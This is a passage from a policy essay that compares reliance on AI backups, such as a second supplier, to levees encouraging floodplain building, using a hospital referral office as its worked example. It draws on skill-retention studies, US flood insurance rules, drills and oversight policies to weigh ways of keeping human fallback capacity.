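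A larger experiment found that one AI program harmed learning and another did not. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with one of two AI programs or with none. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and a tutor that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

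These studies make it likely that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and plausible that experts lose some skill too. They also suggest that the loss is avoidable. None of them involved a backup or lasted long enough to show what years of delegation would do.

### Whether short outages keep people in practice

The hospital's clerks use their old skills twelve days a year with one supplier and one day a year with two. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who always delegates the same share of tasks ends up with a skill of (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp). If the clerks work 250 days a year and delegate everything except on outage days, their skill depends mainly on how strong forgetting is:

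| Strength of forgetting (Δ) | Twelve outage days a year | One outage day a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the standard setting) | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

With strong forgetting, the clerks lose nearly all their skill even if the AI fails every month, so a backup removes almost no useful practice. With weak forgetting, monthly outages preserve nearly two-thirds of their skill, and with a backup they lose most of that. The levee argument therefore depends on forgetting being about as weak as in the lower row.

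*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of similar intervals, which randomly assigned health-care workers to practise CPR every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly met the standard for excellent performance, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. The monthly result is less certain because only 26 members of that group finished the trial, against 46 to 48 in each of the others, and those who stayed may have been the most motivated.

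This suggests that a brief monthly exercise can preserve a skill that a yearly one does not. But the health-care workers practised with equipment that corrected them, whereas clerks in an outage are trying to clear a queue and may never learn which referrals they sent to the wrong department. An outage also gives practice only to the clerks on duty that day, and only if managers don't wait for the AI to come back.

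Some skills also need less practice than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and noticing failed instruments. By analogy, a clerk may remember for years how to use the referral form but lose the judgement to decide which patient is urgent. A morning spent filling in forms might then make everyone feel prepared without restoring that judgement.

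No study has yet compared the skills of people whose AI fails often with those of people whose AI rarely fails. Short outages probably preserve some simple skills and remind managers that the AI can stop, much as small floods keep people aware that a river can flood. The hospital's clerks may get some practice during these outages, but 480 hours of work go undone each year.

### What safety engineers may stop noticing

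People may also do worse work while AI is running, even if they have lost no skill. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) sets out a theory of how this could happen to engineers who look for dangers in new machines. The "shadow" is whatever an engineer fails to consider because an AI-written analysis has already framed the problem.

Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics writing might list mechanical faults and collisions but leave out what could happen when someone with dementia doesn't understand a warning signal. An engineer who starts from that list will tend to look for more mechanical faults. Siddique estimates that checking the list takes 60% to 70% of the engineer's effort, which leaves less time to look for what is missing. If the engineer thinks of a new danger, it may seem less serious because the AI didn't list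 it. Managers who see a first draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis.

In the theory, these four effects multiply. If each left an engineer with 80% of the remaining ability to find dangers, the engineer would end up with 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original ability. The 80% is invented, and Siddique's 60% to 70% is an estimate, not a measurement. The effects are plausible because other researchers have found that people give too much weight to first suggestions and to automated advice, but the theory still needs testing on real safety teams.

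Siddique thinks the order of work matters more than how good the AI is. If engineers finish their own analysis before they see the AI's list of dangers, the list cannot narrow their first search, and it may add dangers they missed. At the hospital, a senior clerk could likewise sort a sample of referrals before looking at the AI's decisions. A second AI supplier wouldn't help with this problem, because the clerk would still begin with an AI's answer.

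### Lost capacity and lost influence

The levee model describes the loss of skill and the difficulty of withdrawing fairly well. After decades of building, a town can't easily leave its flood plain, and a hospital that has closed its clerical office can't easily stop using AI. This can do harm even without an outage. If the hospital found that its AI was sending poor patients to the back of the queue, it would need people who could take over the work while someone corrected the problem.

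Levees are a poor model for how AI dependence affects political influence, however, because they tend to increase the influence of the people behind them. Eight hundred households behind a levee have more votes than two hundred, and a government will protect a populated flood plain that it would have refused to protect when empty. Kulveit and colleagues fear that relying more on AI will instead give people less power over institutions.

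Manual capacity and influence can also vary separately. Most voters couldn't run a waterworks, but they can vote out a council that runs it badly. A hospital could keep its clerks in practice and still give them no say in how it uses AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. Switching off the AI for a day would test how much work the clerks could do without it, but not whether anyone has to listen to them. To track influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

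Manual capacity matters for influence when people want to take decisions back from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A parliament could vote to return referrals, benefit claims or court judgments to human officials, but the vote would achieve little if nobody still knew how to do the work.

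## Which backups limit dependence and which deepen it

People who hold the third position think a backup's effect on dependence varies with an organisation's policy, meaning which backup it chooses and what rules it attaches, such as a limit on what it delegates.

Decades of evidence from flood policy show mixed results for such rules. There is much less evidence on how different AI backups affect the organisations that buy them.

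### Five backups compared

Apart from a second supplier, the hospital could run a smaller AI model on its own computers, which would still draft simple letters if every outside supplier failed. It could write a fixed procedure that doesn't use AI, such as a printed list of symptoms that make a referral urgent. It could train staff to handle the cases that no list covers. Or it could run the service without AI for several weeks to test whether it could continue without it.

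Nobody has compared these five directly. In the table, E marks an effect observed in a similar setting, and I marks an inference.

| Backup | Outage losses | Delegation | Manual capacity | Cost of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI supplier | Fall (I), but both suppliers can fail together (E) | Probably rises (I) | Probably falls (I) | Lower for one supplier, no lower for AI as a whole (I) |
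| Smaller local model | Fall for simple tasks, even if all outside suppliers fail (I) | Probably rises, but less (I) | Probably falls for simple tasks (I) | Lower for suppliers, no lower for AI as a whole (I) |
| Fixed procedure without AI | Fall for the tasks it covers (I) | May rise if managers feel reassured (I) | Rises if staff practise it (I) | Slightly lower (I) |
| Trained staff | Fall for most tasks (I) | May rise if managers feel reassured (I) | Rises with frequent practice (E) | Lower (I) |
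| Tested ability to stop | Fall most in long outages (I) | May fall once managers see how much they have delegated (I) | Rises (I) | Lower (I) |

The delegation column is the least certain. Human fallbacks might increase delegation too, as experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest, but they also raise manual capacity. If the hospital doubles its delegation to 160 hours a day and its clerks can cover only a quarter of that, a day without AI leaves 120 hours of work undone. If they can cover three-quarters, it leaves 40 hours undone, the same as before the increase.

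Trained staff are a poor substitute for a second supplier in ordinary outages, however. With one supplier, twelve outage days a year and clerks who can cover three-quarters of the 80 hours of work each outage day, the hospital loses 240 hours of work a year. With two suppliers, one outage day a year and clerks who can cover half, it loses 40. The hospital has good reason to want both trained staff and a second supplier.

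A local model would help if a supplier went bankrupt or withdrew its model for weeks, as happened with Claude Fable 5. But if the clerks stop sorting referrals because one model or another is always available to do it, they will lose the skill, whether the backup is a local model or a second supplier.

### What floodplain rules achieved

The US National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968, offers federal flood insurance only in places that regulate building on their flood plains. Communities can stay out, but their residents may then find it hard to get federal disaster aid. More than 22,000 communities had joined by March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Participating communities must require permits for building in the mapped flood zone, where the chance of a flood is at least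 1% a year. Builders there must put the lowest floor of a new house at or above the expected height of the hundred-year flood.

Enforcement is uneven. Two reviews for FEMA, which runs the programme, estimated that 70% to 85% of communities comply with the standards, but only 58% to 70% of buildings comply fully. FEMA can put a community on probation or suspend it.

The rules still seem to have reduced damage a good deal. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) compares land just inside and just outside the original flood-zone boundaries in Florida. Engineers drew these boundaries from crude maps, so flood risk was probably about the same on both sides. Development is now 9% lower just inside the zone. When the rules came in, the share of new houses with raised floors rose by 27 percentage points.

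Ostriker and Russo put these results into a model of the housing market and estimated that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of that reduction came from people building elsewhere, and three-quarters came from raising the houses still built in the flood zone. A raised floor reduces vulnerability, as practice does for the hospital's clerks. The Florida result suggests that a rule can prevent much of the harm even if it does little to stop people from building on a flood plain or, by analogy, from delegating to AI.

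The rules were also expensive and poorly targeted. Raising a house added about 25% to its construction cost. Because the same rules applied everywhere inside the boundary, people took costly precautions in fairly safe places and still built too much in the most dangerous ones. Ostriker and Russo estimated that the policy achieved at best a tenth of the possible gain in welfare. They calculated that a tax matched to each house's flood risk would be worth more than $2,700 per new house. A single rule for every use of AI in a hospital would have the same weakness, because it would treat meeting minutes and urgent referrals alike.

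Builders across the country put up 844,000 homes in flood plains between 2001 and 2019, but most communities showed some restraint. In *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences*, Agopian, Hino and colleagues divided the share of each community's new development that was on its flood plain by the share of its developable land that was there. If a fifth of the developable land is flood plain but only a tenth of new development goes there, the index is 0.5. Of the 18,548 communities, 26% scored above 1, meaning they built more on the flood plain than if they had spread development at random. This doesn't show that flood-plain rules caused the restraint, since people may avoid wet land anyway.

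### An exemption for levees

The index also leaves out much of the land where the levee effect should be strongest. Agopian and colleagues used the official flood zones, which exclude land behind a levee once FEMA accredits the levee as able to hold back the hundred-year flood. The federal building standards and the duty to insure then no longer apply to that land.

In 1980, the head of federal flood insurance recommended a stricter standard for levees, according to the National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013). Levee failures or overtopping had played a part in about a third of all flood disasters, and a hundred-year levee gave less protection than raising each building to the height of the same flood. FEMA also worried that communities were building levees to exactly the hundred-year standard just to escape the flood-zone rules.

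In 1982 a committee of experts recommended requiring insurance on low ground behind every levee not built for a five-hundred-year flood. FEMA's 1985 regulations set engineering standards but left out the insurance requirement. A White House committee made a similar proposal after the Mississippi and Missouri floods of 1993, but neither Congress nor the administration acted on it. Congress had also considered making flood maps show the residual risk behind levees, but had not done so when InsuranceNewsNet's *Congressional Research Service Issues In Focus White Paper on Nonfederal Levee Safety* appeared.

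A regulator would make the same mistake if it excused a hospital from practising how to work without AI as soon as the hospital had a second supplier. Hospitals would have a reason to buy the cheapest backup that qualified, and their clerks would stop practising just as failures became rare.

Insurance can also encourage building because it covers part of owners' losses. Browne, Dehring and colleagues (2019), in *Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?*, found that joining the programme increased house building in Florida's inland counties but reduced it in coastal counties with an average amount of flood-zone land. The programme's building rules may have outweighed the attraction of insurance only where they covered enough land.

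A programme that enforces a rule can be interrupted. The National Flood Insurance Program could not issue new policies during the 2025 government shutdown, according to Mondaq's *What The Government Shutdown Revealed About The Vulnerabilities*. Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026, as NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026) reported. The building standards should survive a lapse because they are state and local law, but communities would have less reason to enforce them.

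### Moving houses and moving levees

Governments can also try to undo settlement. Federal grants help communities buy, raise or move flood-prone houses, and Congress set aside $700 million a year for this from 2022 to 2026. In 2022 FEMA offered $60 million in faster grants to four states hit by Hurricane Ida, and committed $40.3 million of it within a year.

Buying people out costs far more than keeping them away in the first place. In the invented town, buying the 600 new houses for $150 million would save $0.9 million a year in expected flood losses, so the purchase would take more than 160 years to pay for itself, ignoring what the empty land is worth. A buyout makes more sense for houses that flood often. The hospital would also spend less by limiting what it delegates now than by closing the clerical office and rebuilding it later.

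Another option is to move the levee back, which gives the river more room and leaves some land unprotected. The Institute for Resilient Infrastructure Systems at the University of Georgia modelled this for a levee on the Missouri River in a farming area near Brownville, Nebraska. Moving it back 1,000 metres would return about 18% of the protected flood plain to the river. The estimated benefits were 2.97 times the cost, including almost $10 million a year in avoided flood damage. Smaller moves did worse because building a new levee is expensive however far back it goes. Nobody has tried this at Brownville, and the model assumes that farming stops on the land outside the new levee.

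Levees can also shift risk to other people. Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019) point out in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management* that straightened rivers between levees flow faster and raise flood risk downstream. They argue for using alternatives alongside levees.

The Dutch government did this on a large scale after severe floods in 1993 and 1995. Its Room for the River programme moved dykes inland, lowered flood plains and dug channels to carry floodwater around towns. It has cost more than €2.2 billion, and the original 30 projects were complete by 2018, according to the University of Sydney's *Making room for the rivers*. Utrecht University's *Room for the River* describes the programme's two aims as flood safety and a better landscape.

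People who live nearby seem to value giving rivers more room. Delta's *'Room for the Rivers' programme benefits households and municipalities* reports that some houses are worth 15% more than they would be if the government had only raised the dykes. But more expensive houses mean larger losses if a flood still gets through, and a pleasant riverside may attract more houses. The programme does not by itself stop people from building behind the dykes.

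Researchers haven't settled on a remedy. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (2022) reviewed 42 papers and found that most called for more research. Twelve recommended stronger planning control, and two-thirds of those were about the United States. Others suggested insurance, relocation, better modelling or clearer warnings. Only one favoured protecting individual houses, with flood doors and windows, although raised floors provided most of the protection in Florida. The review doesn't measure how often any of these recommendations succeeded. Planning rules may still have limited American flood losses, and they are one possible reason why Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect had reversed.

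### Limits on delegation

The closest equivalent of zoning would be a ban on delegating certain decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with exceptions such as when the person explicitly consents. The EU's AI Act will also require that people can oversee and interrupt high-risk systems, though that part does not apply yet. Neither rule ensures that anyone could take over the work if the system were stopped.

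A rule modelled on raised floors would let the hospital delegate as much as it liked, provided that it limited the work nobody could cover:

work delegated per day × (1 − manual capacity) ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 40 hours a day, the hospital's present level. To delegate 160 hours, the hospital would need clerks who could cover 120 of them (75%). To delegate 400, it would need clerks who could cover 360 (90%). Once the hospital reaches the limit, each extra hour it delegates requires another hour of human cover. This would cancel much of the saving, unless the clerks had other work that could wait during an outage. The rule therefore makes sense only for work where delay is dangerous, such as urgent referrals.

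Regulators could charge for delegation instead of limiting it, as Ostriker and Russo suggest for flood risk. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a small penalty on each delegated task was enough to keep Ben practising. Nobody has tested charges or limits on real organisations that use AI.

### Drills, pilots and planned outages

US hospitals that take Medicare patients must hold two emergency exercises a year. The exercises can cover many kinds of emergency, so a hospital could meet the requirement and never practise working without AI. The best evidence for frequent practice comes from the CPR trial, in which monthly practice worked far better than yearly. A yearly drill may therefore reveal missing forms and forgotten passwords but be too infrequent to keep clerks skilled.

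Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand in difficult situations, such as slow flight or flight with unreliable speed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration also encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was not well positioned to determine how often they did.

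Airline accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from them whether this training works. Casner and colleagues' simulator study suggests that pilots need practice in keeping track of their position more than in handling the controls. Drills for clerks should likewise focus on judging urgency.

Some technology companies switch off their own systems on purpose. Google does this with Chubby, and Netflix built a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to write software that can handle the failures. These practices are voluntary, and the evidence for them is mostly engineers' experience. A hospital could do the same with its AI, starting with work that can safely wait. The second supplier would still protect it against real outages, and managers would regularly see what happens without AI.

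### Exit plans for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a firm buys a technology service for a critical or important function, it must plan how to leave the supplier without disrupting its business. It must test the plan and identify alternatives, such as switching to another supplier or doing the work in-house. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems.

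These rules make it easier to leave a supplier, but not necessarily to stop using AI. A bank could have a sound plan for moving its fraud checks to another company's model, yet have no staff who can check a payment without a model. Even if the bank did the work in-house, it might do so with its own model. To limit dependence on AI, supervisors would also have to ask for a plan that uses no AI, at least for the most important functions.

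The act is too recent for good evidence on whether it works. Supervisors could learn more by timing banks as they move a service in a test than by counting how many have written a plan.

### What practice costs

The most obvious objection to drills is the time they take. Suppose five clerks each spend two hours a month sorting referrals without AI, and this keeps the hospital's manual capacity at 50% instead of zero. The practice takes 120 hours a year. If the hospital delegates 80 hours of work a day to AI, the practice saves 40 hours of work on each day when both suppliers fail. If that happens once a year, the drills take three times as many hours as they save.

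A manager who counts only the hospital's own hours would cancel the drills. They would be worth the time if an hour of undone referrals did harm worth more than three times an hour of clerks' time, or if joint outages averaged more than three days a year. One thirty-day outage every ten years would be just enough. The case for drills therefore depends on harm to patients and on long outages, and is weak for office work that can wait.

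Another objection is that idle capacity decays. Clerks forget how to sort referrals, printed lists go out of date, and a local model that nobody uses may no longer work with the hospital's other software. The best answer is to keep some of it in use. If clerks sorted a random sample of referrals before seeing the AI's decisions, they would stay in practice and might also catch the AI's mistakes, so the hospital would benefit from the spending even in a year without an outage.

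Competition also discourages drills, because a company that pays for them has higher costs than a rival that skips them, and customers can't see the difference until both lose their AI. An industry-wide rule removes most of this disadvantage. Insurers or public buyers could also ask for recent drill results before they cover or hire a company that relies on AI, much as communities accepted limits on building to get flood insurance. But compliance with floodplain rules has been patchy, which suggests that some companies would still do the minimum.

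### A fallback that exists only on paper

A hospital may also have a human fallback that looks good in a document but fails in an outage. Ben Green made a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some allow officials to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

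Green argued from earlier research that people mostly can't oversee algorithms the way these policies expect. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they often make the decision worse. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will check it, and when something goes wrong, the official gets the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the algorithm.

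This is close to the levee argument, with the official in place of the levee. But Green was writing about people who supervise a working algorithm, and the hospital's clerks would have to work without one. Someone who is bad at spotting an AI's mistakes may still sort referrals well alone. His evidence is a good reason not to trust an untested human fallback, but it doesn't show that human fallbacks fail.

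Levee accreditation had the same fault. Officials accepted many levees without inspecting them because the federal government had built them or they had survived a large flood. In 2006 a committee of federal agencies found that many levees on the flood maps had never been checked against the official criteria. Nor did anyone regularly check whether accredited levees had deteriorated.

Green proposes that before an agency can use an algorithm, it must show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works in practice, and the public must approve the plan. Similarly, the hospital would let the AI take over urgent referrals only after the clerks had passed a test of handling them without it, and would repeat the test regularly. The test should also cut off any login service or network that the AI and the clerks share, since an outage like Cloudflare's could stop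 both.

### Early signs of growing dependence

The hospital could find out whether a backup is deepening its dependence before both suppliers fail. With invented figures, its records might look like this:

| | Before the second supplier | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage days per year | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Work delegated per day | 80 hours | 100 hours | 160 hours |
| Manual capacity | 50% | 40% | 25% |
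| Work nobody could cover on an outage day | 40 hours | 60 hours | 120 hours |
| Work lost per year | 480 hours | 60 hours | 120 hours |
| Time to restore urgent referrals by hand | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 days |

The hospital now loses three times as much work on an outage day, but managers who look only at the work lost each year would miss this and see the backup as a clear success. To notice it, they would have to look at delegation and manual capacity together, because delegation can safely grow if manual capacity keeps up, and a fall in manual capacity matters little if the hospital delegates only trivial work.

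The time needed to restore service by hand has to be measured in a test. Staff would switch off the AI and record how long it takes until urgent referrals go out on time again. They should also record how long they can keep working by hand, since clerks who manage well for an afternoon may be exhausted by the third day.

The index that Agopian and colleagues used for flood plains could show whether managers are becoming less cautious about what they delegate. If 30% of the work that AI could do is urgent, but only 6% of newly delegated work is, the index is 0.2. If it rises to 0.8 in the year after the hospital adds a backup, managers are no longer holding back much of the urgent work. The index may have risen because the AI became more accurate, so the hospital would have to compare the rise with any change in departments without a backup.

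The hospital should make the same comparison for staffing by counting the clerks who have recently sorted referrals unaided, because a total headcount would include people who have never done it. The count should begin before managers announce the backup, since training may stop as soon as people expect the change. If the number falls as fast in departments with one supplier as in those with a backup, AI itself is a more likely cause than the backup.
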